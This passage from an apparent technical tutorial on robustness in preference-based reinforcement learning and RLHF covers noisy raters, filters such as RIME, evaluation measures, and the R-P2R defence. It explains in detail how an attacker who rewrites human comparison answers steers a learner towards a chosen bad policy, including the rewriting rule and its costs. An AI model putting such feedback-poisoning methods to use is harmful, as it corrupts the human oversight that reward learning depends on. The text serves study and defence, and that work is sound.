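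They compared online RLHF with their own method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR). It starts from a flawed reward function written by a person, which in the garden also pays the agent for visiting the sprinkler square. PBRR then learns a correction to add to it. In each round, simulated people compare runs of the policy trained on the corrected reward with runs of a fixed reference policy, which waters only a few of the tomatoes. The correction has to fit the answers under two further pressures:

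- Where the original reward already ranks a pair correctly, training pushes the correction for both runs towards zero.
- Where it ranks a pair wrongly, training pushes the correction for the preferred run towards zero, so that the correction mostly lowers the reward of the other run.

Without these pressures, the correction raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did. The agent then copied the reference policy and didn't explore the tomatoes on the other side of the garden. Another method, which corrects the same flawed reward without a reference policy, also got stuck. Its agent headed straight for the sprinkler and learned from the comparisons to value the three tomatoes along the way, so it never tried the ones in the top half of the garden. Both agents failed because the comparisons covered too little of the garden, even though nobody had tampered with the answers.

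PBRR was steadier than online RLHF and learned from fewer comparisons. The researchers ran each method with three random seeds, then added six more and averaged the middle five results, because in several settings the results were heavy-tailed or fell into two groups. With nine seeds, PBRR did significantly better than every rival in the garden in at least one round, and no rival did significantly better than PBRR once the comparisons had begun. PBRR does depend on a useful starting reward, and it didn't reach near-optimal performance in the garden when the researchers replaced the hand-written reward with a randomly initialised network.

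An average over a few runs can therefore be misleading. If an attack succeeds completely in two of five runs and fails in the other three, the average looks like partial success, which no run showed. Plotting every run avoids this.

### What to measure and what each measure hides

Action counts are the easiest measure on the grid. Yang and colleagues count how often the agent takes the best action and how often it takes the action that the attacker wants. A total doesn't show when the other actions happened. If an agent had moved right in 97.72% of cases and then moved down for its last 250,000 moves, the total would drop by only about one percentage point, even though the final policy was the worst possible. Counting the last part of the run separately would reveal the change. Action counts are of little use in the garden because the best move depends on which tomatoes the agent has already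 watered. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead report the true reward on a scale where 0 is the reference policy and 1 is a policy trained on the true reward.

Regret also accounts for how bad each action is. The 570,195 inferior moves in the clean run would give a regret of about 57,000 if all were up, or about 342,000 if all were down. But regret is a sum over the whole run, so a learner that explored a lot and then settled on the best policy can have the same regret as one that explored little and settled on a slightly worse policy. Plotting regret over time distinguishes them, because the curve flattens only for the first learner.

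The attacker's success depends on how closely the learner follows the target policy. Yang and colleagues measure this with the total variation distance:

TV(π, π′) = ½ Σ |P(τ | π) − P(τ | π′)|

The sum runs over all possible trajectories τ, and P(τ | π) is the probability that policy π produces τ. The distance is 0 for policies that behave identically and 1 for policies that never produce the same trajectory. It also depends on trajectory length. A policy that moves down 90% of the time is 0.1 away from always moving down if each trajectory is one move, and 0.41 away if it is five moves, because all five have to match. A distance of 1 doesn't distinguish an attack that left the agent with the best policy from one that led it to a different wrong policy. Always moving right, which is the best policy, and always moving left are both at distance 1 from always moving down. The measure also ignores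 squares that neither policy reaches, so it would miss a change that mattered only if the agent started somewhere else.

The number of changed answers measures the attacker's effort. Yang and colleagues count the answers that differ from what the person gave, either over all of training (the global attack cost) or for one trajectory (the local attack cost). Both should be exactly zero in a clean run, which is a useful check on the code. In an attacked run, the attacker can interfere with many more comparisons than it changes, because a random answer will often match the honest one it replaces. If the random answers favour each side half the time, only half of the replacements change anything. Yang and colleagues plot the number of trajectories attacked and treat the attack cost as proportional to it, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of a study that counts individual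 flips.

The last measure is whether the learner's confidence set, the reward functions that the data haven't ruled out, still contains the true one. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for P2R relies on this holding throughout training, and in a toy environment a researcher can check it after every update. The check can reveal a problem that isn't visible in regret. In a two-step environment built by Ni and Lai, a learner that ignored the possibility of flipped answers could have lower regret than the robust learners even though its set no longer contained the true reward function.

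The set can also lose the true reward function while the agent behaves well. On the grid, P2R drops any reward function whose squared errors on the measured gaps add up to more than about 0.0000016. Suppose a researcher makes the experiment easier to run by using three million answers per move instead of eight trillion. Random variation in the honest answers then gives each gap an average squared error of about 0.0000014, so the true reward function will probably drop out after two or three measurements, even without an attacker. The estimated rewards would still be accurate to within a few thousandths, and the agent would still learn to move right.

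A confidence set can contain the truth only because it is too wide to exclude anything. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a theoretical version of PBRR on three random environments with 729 possible policies each. With a confidence width as large as their theorem requires, the learner would not have eliminated a single policy in any run of feasible length. They instead used a much smaller width, the smallest they tried that kept the best policy in the set at least 99% of the time on separate test runs. A study that reports how often the set contains the truth should also report how many policies or reward functions the set has ruled out.

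## Adding errors that nobody intended

Once the learner works on honest answers, the researcher can start adding mistakes. The simplest are random flips, in which every answer has the same chance q of turning into its opposite before the learner receives it. If people prefer one behaviour to another at a true rate p, the learner sees it win at the rate

q + (1 − 2q)p

because a share 1 − q of the true wins survive and a share q of the losses turn into wins. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use this model as the baseline for more complicated errors.

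On the grid, people prefer moving right to moving down 64.6% of the time, which reflects a reward gap of 0.6. If 10% of the answers flip, the observed rate falls to 61.7% and the learner infers a gap of 0.47. If 30% flip, the rate falls to 55.8% and the inferred gap to 0.23. As long as the fraction of flipped answers, q, is below 0.5, every win rate moves towards 50% without crossing it, so the learner still ranks the moves correctly. At q = 0.5 the answers are random, and above that the ranking reverses.

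In the first section, changing 150 of the 646 wins for "right" to losses put "down" ahead. Flipping 15% of the same thousand answers at random would turn about 97 wins into losses and 53 losses into wins, leaving "right" ahead by about 602 to 398. Random flips partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can make every flip favor the same action.

Random flips slow the learner down. Flipping each answer with probability q multiplies the difference between two win rates by 1 − 2q and barely changes the scatter in the counts, so the number of comparisons needed to tell the rates apart grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2q)². That factor is 1.6 for q = 0.1, 6.3 for q = 0.3 and 25 for q = 0.4. Ranking "right" above "up" through the fixed reference took about 3,300 honest answers per move. It takes about 5,300 if 10% of the answers flip and 22,000 if 30% do.

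In online training, flips that would otherwise only delay learning can cause a lasting mistake. After ten comparisons of "right" with "down", "down" is ahead about one time in ten without flips and nearly one time in four with 30% flips. A learner that doesn't explore would stop trying "right" once "down" was ahead.

Flips also shrink large gaps more than small ones. With q = 0.1, no win rate can exceed 90%, so no gap can look larger than ln 9, or about 2.2. When people compare five-move runs, the learner estimates a gap of 1.0 as 0.78 and a gap of 3.0 as 1.83. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain run worth 1.0 more than the reference and a gamble with a 40% chance of a run worth 3.0 more and a 60% chance of the reference itself. The gamble is better, since it is worth 1.2 on average, but the learner values it at 0.73 and takes the certain run. Collecting more answers makes the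 learner more confident in this wrong choice.

P2R's guarantee is especially sensitive to random flips. With the settings of Yang and colleagues, flipping one answer in a thousand shifts the measured gap for moving right by about 0.0013. That is enough for P2R to discard the true reward function after a single measurement, although the agent would still learn to move right.

If the flip rate q is known, the learner can undo the bias by calculating (observed rate − q) / (1 − 2q). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of this correction for DPO and puts the flip rate of most real annotation between 5% and 20%. The correction can't restore the lost precision, and a wrong value of q creates a new bias. If 10% of the answers flip and the correction uses 30%, the gap of 0.6 comes out as 1.33. If 30% flip and the correction uses 10%, the gap comes out as 0.29.

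### Raters with habits

People's mistakes often follow patterns. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark that simulates some of them on four robot tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a hole. A simulated teacher compares two clips of 25 or 50 steps, using the task's true reward. The basic teacher, called Oracle, always picks the better clip. Each of the others changes one thing:

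- **Stochastic:** the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.
- **Mistake:** each answer flips with a probability of 10%.
- **Myopic:** a reward counts 10% less for every step that comes after it in the clip.
- **Skip:** the teacher gives no answer if both clips earn too little.
- **Equal:** the teacher calls a tie if the two clips earn nearly the same.

The thresholds for skips and ties are 10% of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length, so they rise as the agent improves. A single fixed threshold would be hard to set because rewards have a different scale in each task.

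Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods, with ten runs each. The better one, PEBBLE, lets the agent explore by itself before it asks for comparisons, and re-scores all its stored experience whenever the reward model changes. Both methods did fairly well with correct answers and often did badly with the Mistake and Stochastic teachers. On the four-legged robot, Quadruped, skips and ties worked better than perfect answers. Because the reward model assumes Bradley-Terry randomness, the Stochastic result shows that a learner can have the right model of its raters and still do badly if it has too few answers.

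B-Pref adds its flips to otherwise perfect answers, so the better clip wins 90% of the time whether it is slightly better or far better. A learner that repeated each question would estimate every gap as 2.2. On the grid, the flips are added to answers that are already random, and the win rates still give some information about the size of the gap. The same flip rate has different effects in the two designs, so a study should report how its raters answer when they make no mistakes.

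Myopic raters create a bias that averaging doesn't remove. In a 50-step clip, the last seven steps carry more than half the weight. On the grid, moving right three times and then down twice earns 2.8, while moving down twice, up once and then right twice earns 2.7. A myopic rater prefers the second run 55.7% of the time because it ends well. However, the grid would probably hide the damage, since a move earns the same reward whenever the agent makes it, and right would still look best over many runs. A test of myopia needs a task where the agent can finish well after a wasteful start.

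Ties can erase small differences. Suppose a rater calls a tie whenever two rewards differ by less than 0.15, and the learner counts a tie as half a win for each side. Direct comparisons of right and up then always give 50%, so collecting more answers doesn't separate them. Comparing each with down, the fixed reference, still separates them because the two gaps are 0.6 and 0.5. The fixed reference is less efficient for this pair when raters are honest, but here it is the only design that works.

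In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran PEBBLE with most of these teachers. On the two-legged robot, Walker, its average return was 877 with perfect answers and 763 with the Myopic teacher. On Quadruped, the figures were 620 and 623. Random flips did much more harm, and at a rate of 30% the return on Walker was 431. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts all five of the benchmark's error types to raters who judge one clip at a time.

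### Filtering out false answers

RIME, a method built on PEBBLE, tries to recognise false answers. It relies on the observation that neural networks learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an answer that fits the reward model badly is more likely to be wrong. At each update, RIME trains the reward model on the answers that the model considers probable enough, with a threshold that becomes stricter over time. It reverses answers that the model gives a probability below 0.001, trains on those too, and ignores the rest. A filter based on a poor reward model would discard good answers, so RIME first trains the model to predict the bonus that guided the agent's early exploration.

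With 30% flips, RIME raised the return on Walker from 431 to 741 and the success rate at pressing the button from 22% to 80%. Averaged over five flip rates, RIME beat PEBBLE on five of six tasks and matched it on the running robot, Cheetah. RIME needed more answers as the flip rate rose. On Walker with 30% flips, its return was 493 with 500 answers and 741 with 1,000.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues also asked five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' answers disagreed with an expert's hand-written reward, though some of the disagreement may have been about what a good backflip looks like. RIME still learned from 100 answers to do several backflips in a row, and did much better than PEBBLE.

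These experiments, like B-Pref, simulated errors by flipping answers that were otherwise perfect. On the grid, right is the better move, but an honest person still prefers down 35.4% of the time, so a filter that removed every answer favoring down would also remove honest ones. Right would then win every comparison, and the learner could no longer tell how large the gap between the two moves was. Anyone who tests a filter in a toy environment with Bradley-Terry raters should check the estimated gaps as well as the ranking.

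The later paper *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) argued that a single model choosing its own training data can reinforce its own errors. Its method trains three reward models, and each picks the 60% of answers in a batch that fit it best and passes them to another model. The agent also learns from one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of answers flipped, TREND reached success rates of up to 90% on robot-arm tasks and beat earlier methods by about 40 to 70 percentage points, even when those methods had the same demonstrations. The demonstrations are free of rater error, so the result doesn't show that comparisons alone would be enough at that flip rate.

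Li and colleagues kept RIME's setup but made the errors depend on what the clips contain. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs on HalfCheetah, another running robot.

| Which answers flip | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Those about similar clips | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Those where the reward model predicts a near tie | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
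| A mix of the last two | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

RIME's filter has trouble with near ties because the reward model gives the wrong answer about the same probability as the right one. Even if only 10% of all answers are false, every answer below the cut-off flips, so q is 1 for those pairs and the learner gets them backwards. On Walker, however, RIME did better with near-tie errors than with random flips at rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. Across eight types of error, at least one method without a filter beat RIME in 94% of the cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped.

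The near-tie errors depend on the learner's reward model, which no human rater can see, so they are more like an attack than carelessness. Confusing two similar clips is a more natural mistake and often does less harm, because similar clips tend to earn similar rewards. In one test, a small vision-language model acted as the rater for a pole-balancing task and got 45.8% of its answers wrong. The agent scored −201, against −2,237 with random flips at the same rate (scores closer to zero are better). A larger model got 7% wrong, but its agent scored −158, against −22 with random flips. That comparison rests on a single run, so the pattern is uncertain. For language models, *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise makes the chance of a flip depend on the content of the two responses.

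### Raters who improve

B-Pref's teachers have the same habits throughout training. Real people may get better at judging, or discover what they want by using the system. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this by adding an error c to the reward gap before the person answers:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + c), where |c| ≤ K × t^(ρ−1)

Here μ is the value of an option, σ is the link function, t is the round number, K is a constant, and ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the errors fade. With K = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the limit on the error is 0.1 in round 100 and 0.01 in round 10,000. With ρ = 1, the limit never shrinks. Within the limit, the errors can be as harmful as possible and can depend on the two options and on everything that happened before.

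The options are points in a space with d dimensions, and one point is best. The paper proves that in the worst case the regret of any learner over T rounds grows at least as fast as

d × max(√T, T^ρ)

even if the learner knows ρ. The √T part is the cost of learning from honest answers, so errors that fade with ρ at or below 0.5 don't make regret grow faster. Slower fading does. Over 100,000 rounds, √T is about 316 and T^0.75 is about 5,600.

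In the proof, if one direction is better than the other by less than the allowed error, the error can cancel the difference exactly. The answers then look the same whichever direction is better, and the learner has to guess. The researchers had hoped that fading errors would be easier to learn from than arbitrary ones with the same total. Their bound has the same form as earlier bounds for arbitrary tampering, but they call this only a hint that the two problems are equally hard, because the earlier results cover different sets of options and rewards.

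The RoSMID algorithm compares its current option with a random nearby one and takes a small step that depends on which wins. The step size is proportional to 1/T^max(0.5, ρ), so a false answer moves the learner less when the researcher expects errors to persist. If ρ is known, RoSMID's regret matches the lower bound apart from logarithmic factors. If ρ is unknown, the researcher has to decide how cautious to be, and smaller steps increase regret when the answers turn out to be honest.

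Cheng, Yao and colleagues ran simulations with five dimensions and 100,000 rounds, repeating each value of ρ five times. For ρ from 0.5 up to just below 1, RoSMID's regret grew more slowly than T^ρ, as the theory predicts. When the algorithms weren't told ρ, RoSMID did best. Sparring, which sets two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other and has no guarantee, did about as well. They estimated the growth from the last 1% of the rounds, so the estimate is weak evidence about the early phase, when the errors are largest. The early phase matters more in online RLHF, because the early answers also determine what people compare next.

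The simulations also assume that errors fade over time. Tired raters would get worse, so a toy study should include a run in which errors grow. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a different limit when the learner infers preferences by watching someone who is still learning to act well. If the only assumption is that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, the learner can identify the person's favourite action in each situation but not, in general, how they rank the others.

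### Which errors to simulate, and how to recognise an attack

Every study should include random flips at several rates, added to Bradley-Terry answers if it models honest raters that way. It should also include an error that depends on content, because a low overall flip rate can hide a serious local one. Suppose something blocks the raters' view of the move right from the centre square, and they misjudge it 60% of the time. Moving right then wins 47.1% of the time against the reference and moving up wins 62.2%, so the agent learns to start every episode by moving up. Yet if P2R spreads its measurements evenly over the 205 combinations of square and move that the agent can reach, only about 0.3% of the answers are false. Myopia is relevant only if raters compare runs of several steps, and skips and ties only if the study allows them.

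In a toy environment, the researcher can log each honest answer next to the one the learner received. With 15% random flips, 97 of right's wins against down became losses and 53 of its losses became wins. An attacker who only wants right to lose would turn wins into losses but not the reverse. The blocked view can also produce lopsided errors, so they don't prove intent.

Without that log, the researcher can compare the win rates with the known rewards. With 30% of answers flipped at random, right beats down 55.8% of the time, up 54.9%, staying put 53.0% and left 51.0%. An attacker who tampers only with answers about right could produce the same 55.8%, but up, staying put and left would still beat down 62.2%, 57.4% and 52.5% of the time, and no single flip rate explains all four numbers.

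The most useful control is a second run with the same number of flips in random places. If the learner adopts the target policy only in the attacked run, the choice of which answers to flip made the difference. But errors with no target reduced HalfCheetah's return to almost nothing, so poor performance alone isn't evidence of steering. A study should therefore repeat the attack with several targets. An unintended error might favour one of them, but it wouldn't favour each new target in turn.

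Knowing which rater gave each answer can help too. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, learn a trust value between −1 and 1 for each rater along with the reward model. In a simulation with three reliable raters and one who tended to prefer the worse option, trust averaged 0.84 for the reliable raters and −0.84 for the other. A rater who answered at random got about 0. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, the method followed the majority and learned the reverse of the true reward in all 200 runs. A rater who was adversarial only a quarter or half of the time ended up near zero or slightly above, much like a careless one. This check also depends on the false answers coming from particular raters. The attacker in Yang and colleagues' grid environment intercepts answers after people give them, so it could spread its changes evenly across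 all raters.

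## Running an attack that steers the learner to a chosen behaviour

Most of the errors in the previous section made the learner worse without pushing it towards any particular behaviour. Yang and colleagues designed an attack that pushes the learner towards a chosen behaviour. The attacker can replace any of the person's answers before it reaches P2R, but cannot control the agent's moves, the environment or the learning algorithm.

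### Rewriting the answers

The target policy has to be deterministic, with one fixed action in each state. Whenever P2R requests a comparison between a new trajectory and the reference, the attacker goes through these steps:

1. It checks whether every action in the new trajectory is the one that the target policy would take.
2. If so, it passes on the person's answer unchanged.
3. If not, it throws the answer away and draws a new one at random. The new trajectory wins with probability σ(−r₀), where σ is the link function and r₀ is the true reward of the reference. This is how often an honest person would prefer a trajectory worth nothing to the reference.

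The answers that reach P2R now fit a false reward function, which gives trajectories that follow the target their true reward and all others zero. P2R cannot detect the attack, because the false answers are random in exactly the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts. It estimates the false rewards as accurately as it would the true ones.

The target policy is the best policy under the false rewards, however bad it is under the true ones, because only trajectories that follow the target receive any reward, and the target policy produces them at least as often as any other policy.

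The attack would not work if the target behaviour mixed actions. If the attacker wanted the agent to move down half the time and move left the other half, it would keep the answers about both moves unaltered. The learner would then discover that moving left earns more and always do that.

### The attack on the grid

Yang and colleagues chose the worst move, down, as the target action in every square. The reference is the move down from the centre, which earns 0.2. The attacker does not change comparisons of down with down, so each side wins half of them and P2R estimates a gap of 0. For every other move, the attacker draws new answers that favour the move with probability σ(−0.2), or 45.0%. Right's win rate falls from 64.6% to 45.0%, and its estimated advantage over the reference falls from +0.6 to −0.2. The estimates for up, left and staying put also become −0.2, so the estimate for down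 is 0.2 higher than for any other move.

These win rates would not look suspicious, because 45.0% is well inside the range of honest win rates for single moves.

The attacker could get this result without redrawing the answers, by turning some of a move's wins into losses and changing nothing else. The table gives the share of answers about each move that the attacker has to change.

| Move | Honest win rate against down | Changes needed to reach 50% | Changes needed to reach 45.0% | Changes made by redrawing |
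|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 64.6% | 14.6% | 19.5% | 51.5% |
| Up | 62.2% | 12.2% | 17.2% | 51.2% |
| Stay | 57.4% | 7.4% | 12.4% | 50.7% |
| Left | 52.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 50.2% |

Changing just over 14.6% of the answers about moving right is enough to rank it below moving down, whereas flipping 30% of answers at random left moving right ahead. To make moving down look best, the attacker has to push all four other moves below 50%, since otherwise the learner would choose whichever one was still ahead. If P2R asks equally often about all five moves, this requires changing about 7.4% of all the answers. An attacker who chooses which answers to change can therefore make moving down look best with about a quarter as many flips as the random flipping that left the ranking intact.

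Redrawing is wasteful because it ignores the person's answer. Of the answers about "right", it turns 35.5% from wins into losses, but it also turns 16.0% from losses into wins, which works against the attacker.

An attack that makes the other moves only slightly worse than down would change few answers but work slowly. UCBVI-BF keeps trying a move until its uncertainty bonus, about 14/√n after n tries, falls below the gap to the best move. With a gap of 0.2, this takes about 5,000 tries in each square. If the attacker changes 14.8% of the answers about moving right and leaves a gap of only 0.01, the learner needs about two million tries of right alone, and eight million if the other three moves are equally close. Yang and colleagues' runs contain only five million episodes, each starting at the centre, so the agent would still be exploring there when training ended.

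### What happened in the simulation

Over five independent runs, the attacked learner came to move down in the squares where the clean learner had moved right. It took the target action far more often than the best action. An agent that always moves down earns 1.0 per episode, while one that always moves right earns 4.0.

Yang and colleagues plot the action counts on a logarithmic scale and give no exact figures for the attacked runs, which makes those runs hard to compare with the 97.72% best-move rate in the clean runs. The attacked learner probably settled sooner, because down leads every other move by 0.2 under the false rewards, whereas right leads up by only 0.1 under the true rewards.

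The attack's success on this grid isn't surprising, because the attacker controls every answer and the learner has no other evidence about rewards. The experiment is more useful as a check that exploration doesn't let the learner overcome the attack, since P2R returns the same stored false reward each time the agent retries a move.

### How small is the cost?

Yang and colleagues argue that the attacker needs to attack relatively few trajectories because a learner that has come to favour the target behaviour stops trying others. In their simulation, the number of attacked trajectories grows more slowly than the total.

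P2R would flatten this curve even if the attack had failed and the agent had kept moving right. P2R stores its estimates, so the attacker has to falsify the answers about each move in each square only once. The grid has 484 combinations of a square and a move other than down, and the agent can reach only 164 of them. Once P2R has queried those, the attacker has no more answers to falsify. A flat curve therefore doesn't show that the learner has adopted the target.

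The attack touches few combinations during 25 million moves, but it falsifies many answers. With m at about 8 trillion comparisons per combination, the attacker redraws about 1.3 quadrillion answers, which is 80% of all the answers that P2R collects. About 670 trillion of them change, or 41% of all the answers collected.

The theorems don't settle the question. One bounds the number of answers the attacker changes by m times the number of episodes that the learning algorithm needs, as if P2R stored nothing. A corollary accounts for the storage and lowers the bound to m times the eluder dimension. But P2R's own guarantee limits the total number of answers it requests to the same figure, so the corollary would hold even for an attacker who changed every answer.

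The number of changed answers also depends heavily on m, which the researcher chooses. With three million answers per combination, the same attack would change about 250 million answers instead of 670 trillion, but the share would still be 41%. Studies should report the share as well as the number, because the number alone makes it hard to tell whether the learner is easy to mislead or the researcher collected few answers.

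The attack can require much less tampering against a learner that gets one answer per round. *Dueling Bandit* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks a dueling-bandit algorithm called Relative Upper Confidence Bound (RUCB). RUCB keeps an option as a candidate for the best as long as it could plausibly win at least half of its comparisons with every rival. The attacker intervenes only when the target is one of the two options being compared, redrawing the answer so that the target wins with a fixed probability above one half.

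Each rival eventually loses to the target often enough for RUCB to drop it. Lyu and colleagues prove that the attacker's cost grows in proportion to K ln T, where K is the number of options and T is the number of rounds. The learner chooses the target in all but about K² ln T rounds, up to a constant factor.

One square of the grid can be treated as a problem of this kind, with five moves and 25 million rounds. If the attacker makes the move "down" win 60% of its comparisons, the formula in the proof gives about 3,200 comparisons with "down" before a rival move drops out for good, under typical settings (a confidence parameter of 1 and a 1% chance of failure per rival). Eliminating all four rivals takes about 12,700 comparisons, and the attacker changes about 6,600 answers. Doubling the length of training would add fewer than 100 comparisons per rival.

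The difference comes from how the two learners collect answers. RUCB chooses what to ask next after each answer, so it soon stops asking about moves that seem to lose. P2R collects all m answers about a move before it gives the learning algorithm any reward for it, so the attacker has to keep falsifying answers long after the result is clear. With RUCB, the amount the attacker has to falsify grows slowly only if the attack succeeds, because the learner keeps comparing the target with its rivals until it estimates that the target is better.

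An attacker who can only flip answers in a fixed dataset can't always steer the learner to the target. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang and colleagues study this kind of attacker, who can't add comparisons. If the dataset compares only right with up, no pattern of flips can show that down is better than both. For direct preference optimisation with a simple class of policies, they work out how hard the honest data would pull the policy away from the target if training started there. Each flip can offset at most 2β of this pull, where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With β = 0.5, a pull of 100 takes at least 100 flips, and there may be no combination of flips that cancels it. Deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it efficiently in every case, so their analysis assumes that such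 a combination exists. The online attacker doesn't have this problem on the grid, because the agent tries every move and P2R queries each one.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The attack assumes that the attacker intercepts every answer. If it intercepts and redraws only half of the answers about each move, right wins 54.8% of its comparisons with down, up 53.6%, staying put 51.2% and left 48.8%, so the learner still chooses right. With this rule, the attacker has to intercept about 74.5% of the answers about right before down looks better. An attacker who turned every intercepted win into a loss would need to intercept only 22.6% of them. Varying this share shows the point at which the learner's choice changes, which is more informative than a single run with total control.

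The attacker also has to know the true reward of the reference, because the rule uses it to set the false win rate. This number is available in a simulation, but nobody knows it in ordinary RLHF. On the grid, a rough guess would be enough. If the attacker guesses that the reference earns 0.5, it draws answers that favour the other moves 37.8% of the time, and those moves appear to be worth 0.5 less than down instead of 0.2 less. A guess harms the attack only if it is close to zero, because all the moves then look almost equally good. Lyu and colleagues' attack avoids this problem because it needs no knowledge of the true preferences.

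Yang and colleagues also make a stricter assumption, that the reference either follows the target policy or has a true reward of zero. On the grid, they meet this by using the move down from the centre. But Wang and colleagues' version of P2R gets its reference by running a random policy. If that policy picks each of the five moves with equal probability, the reference is down only one time in five, and none of the other moves earns zero.

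Suppose the reference is the move up from the centre, which earns 0.7, and the target is still down. Honest answers give down a value of −0.5 relative to the reference, and the attacker gives the other moves −0.7. But P2R sets the gap between the reference and itself to 0 without using human feedback, so up from the centre looks better than any other move. An agent that doesn't slip moves up from the centre, comes back down because down looks best in the next square, and moves up again. In a five-move episode, it follows the target only twice.

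The requirement is stricter than necessary. Suppose the target is left and the reference is down from the centre. Left gets its honest estimate of +0.1, the reference stays at 0 and every other move falls to −0.2, so the learner moves left everywhere, as the attacker wants. The attack works in this example because the target earns more than the reference. An attacker who wants the worst behaviour is most likely to have trouble, because almost any reference will be better than the target, and the attacker would then have to falsify the answers about the target too.

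The proof that the target becomes the best policy also relies on comparisons of whole trajectories, while the grid experiment compares single moves in five-move episodes. One wrong move makes a whole trajectory worthless, but when single moves are compared, the agent loses only that move's reward and can still earn the others.

In an example with two rooms, moving down keeps the agent in the same room and earns 0.1 in the first room and 0.9 in the second. The attacker wants the agent always to move down and sets the reward for every other move to zero. An agent that starts in the first room earns 0.5 over five moves if it always moves down, but 3.6 if it first moves to the second room and then moves down four times. The learner therefore doesn't move down on its first move. The attacker could prevent this by also falsifying the answers about moving down in the second room. This problem doesn't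 appear in the grid because moving down earns 0.2 in every square, so the agent gains nothing by going elsewhere first.

Comparing whole runs creates a different difficulty, because the learner gets no credit for coming close to the target. A run with four downs and one right gets the same false reward as one with five rights. An agent that chose its moves at random would complete five downs about once in 3,125 episodes. The theorem assumes a learning algorithm that explores well enough to find such rare rewards.

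### How close the learner gets to the target

Yang and colleagues first prove that, with high probability, the learned policy earns a total reward within ε of the best possible under the false rewards. They then claim the stronger result that the learned policy's total variation distance from the target policy is at most ε/H, where H is the episode length. This distance is the probability that the learned policy departs from the target at some point in an episode.

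The argument starts from the reward that the learned policy gives up. For each trajectory τ that the target policy can produce, let p(τ) be the probability that it does so, r(τ) the true reward, and q(τ) the probability that the learned policy chooses the target's action at every step. Since all other trajectories have a false reward of zero, the first result implies

Σ p(τ) r(τ) (1 − q(τ)) ≤ ε

The distance from the target is the same sum without r(τ). If every target trajectory earned the maximum reward H, dividing by H would give the claimed bound. The proof sets r(τ) to H on the grounds that the inequality holds for every true reward function, including one that gives H to all target trajectories.

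The substitution isn't valid because the learner trained on one particular reward function, and a policy that is nearly optimal for those rewards may be far from optimal for others. We can still conclude that the distance is at most ε/r_min, where r_min is the smallest reward that any target trajectory earns, so the guarantee weakens as the target gets worse.

The settings from the grid give a counterexample. With ε = 0.1 and H = 5, the claimed limit on the distance from the target is 0.02. A run of five downs earns 1.0. Suppose people compare whole runs, and the learned policy starts with right in one episode out of ten and otherwise always moves down. Its average reward is 0.1 below the best, which is within ε, but its distance from the target is 0.1, five times the claimed limit.

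The theorem allows an even larger distance from the target when the feedback compares single moves. Each move other than down lowers the agent's false reward by only 0.2, so a policy that moves right on its first move in half of all episodes also stays within 0.1 of the best false reward, even though its distance from the target is 0.5. The theorem can't guarantee smaller distances than these, but the simulated learner came much closer to the target.

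The guarantee no longer holds if the target behaviour has a true reward of zero. If that were the case for moving down, the attacker would set the other moves to zero as well, and the learner would have no reason to prefer down.

This step appears in the online manuscript. Yang and colleagues published the paper in *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* in 2025, and anyone relying on the theorem should check whether the journal version repairs the proof.

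The flaw doesn't protect the learner, because the attacker can easily change the rule. The attacker can make the other moves look worse than the target by a fixed amount, instead of making them look worthless. Even if down earned zero, the attacker could make every other move win only 45.0% of its comparisons with down, and P2R would estimate that down was better by 0.2. Lyu and colleagues' rule similarly fixes how often the target wins, regardless of how good the target is. A larger margin keeps the learner closer to the target but requires more false answers. To make right look 0.5 worse than down, the attacker has to change at least 26.8% of the answers about right from wins to losses, compared with 19.5% for a margin of 0.2.

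## Defending the learner when only some answers are false

The attacker in the previous section could rewrite every answer, and Yang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can protect a learner from that. Defences therefore assume the attacker has a limited flip budget, C. The learner knows C, or an upper bound on it, but doesn't know which answers are false or how the attacker chooses them.

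### Raising the averaged answers

Robust Preference-to-Reward (R-P2R), the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, changes one step of P2R, the interface that asks each comparison m times and converts the win rate into a reward. C is the largest number of flips among the m answers about one trajectory. R-P2R measures the win rate as before, then raises it by a fraction of its distance from 1:

adjusted rate = observed rate + C/(C + m) × (1 − observed rate)

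If m is 1,000 and the attacker turns 150 of right's 646 wins against down into losses, the observed win rate is 49.6%, and P2R would infer a gap of about −0.02. R-P2R raises the rate to 56.2% and infers a gap of 0.25, still well below the true 0.6. It raises low win rates the most because they are the most likely to result from the attack. A higher reward estimate encourages the learner to keep trying the move.

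Against any attacker within the budget, R-P2R has the same guarantee as P2R, provided that m is at least as large as P2R already requires and also at least

32 C√d / (αε₀)

where d is the eluder dimension, α the smallest slope of the link function and ε₀ the tolerance. A small enough budget therefore costs nothing extra. For larger budgets, m has to grow in proportion to C.

The raise itself contributes little to this protection. R-P2R applies the same increasing function to every win rate it measures, so it can't restore an order that the attacker has reversed. In the example, the honest 50% for moving down in a square other than the centre rises to 56.5%, which keeps down ahead of right. In the centre, the raise does put right ahead, because P2R sets the reference's gap to zero without asking anyone. The raise can also create an error. If the reference were the move right from the centre,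 up would win 47.5% of honest comparisons against it. With C above 5% of m, R-P2R would lift that rate past 50% and rank up above right, even though nobody had changed an answer.

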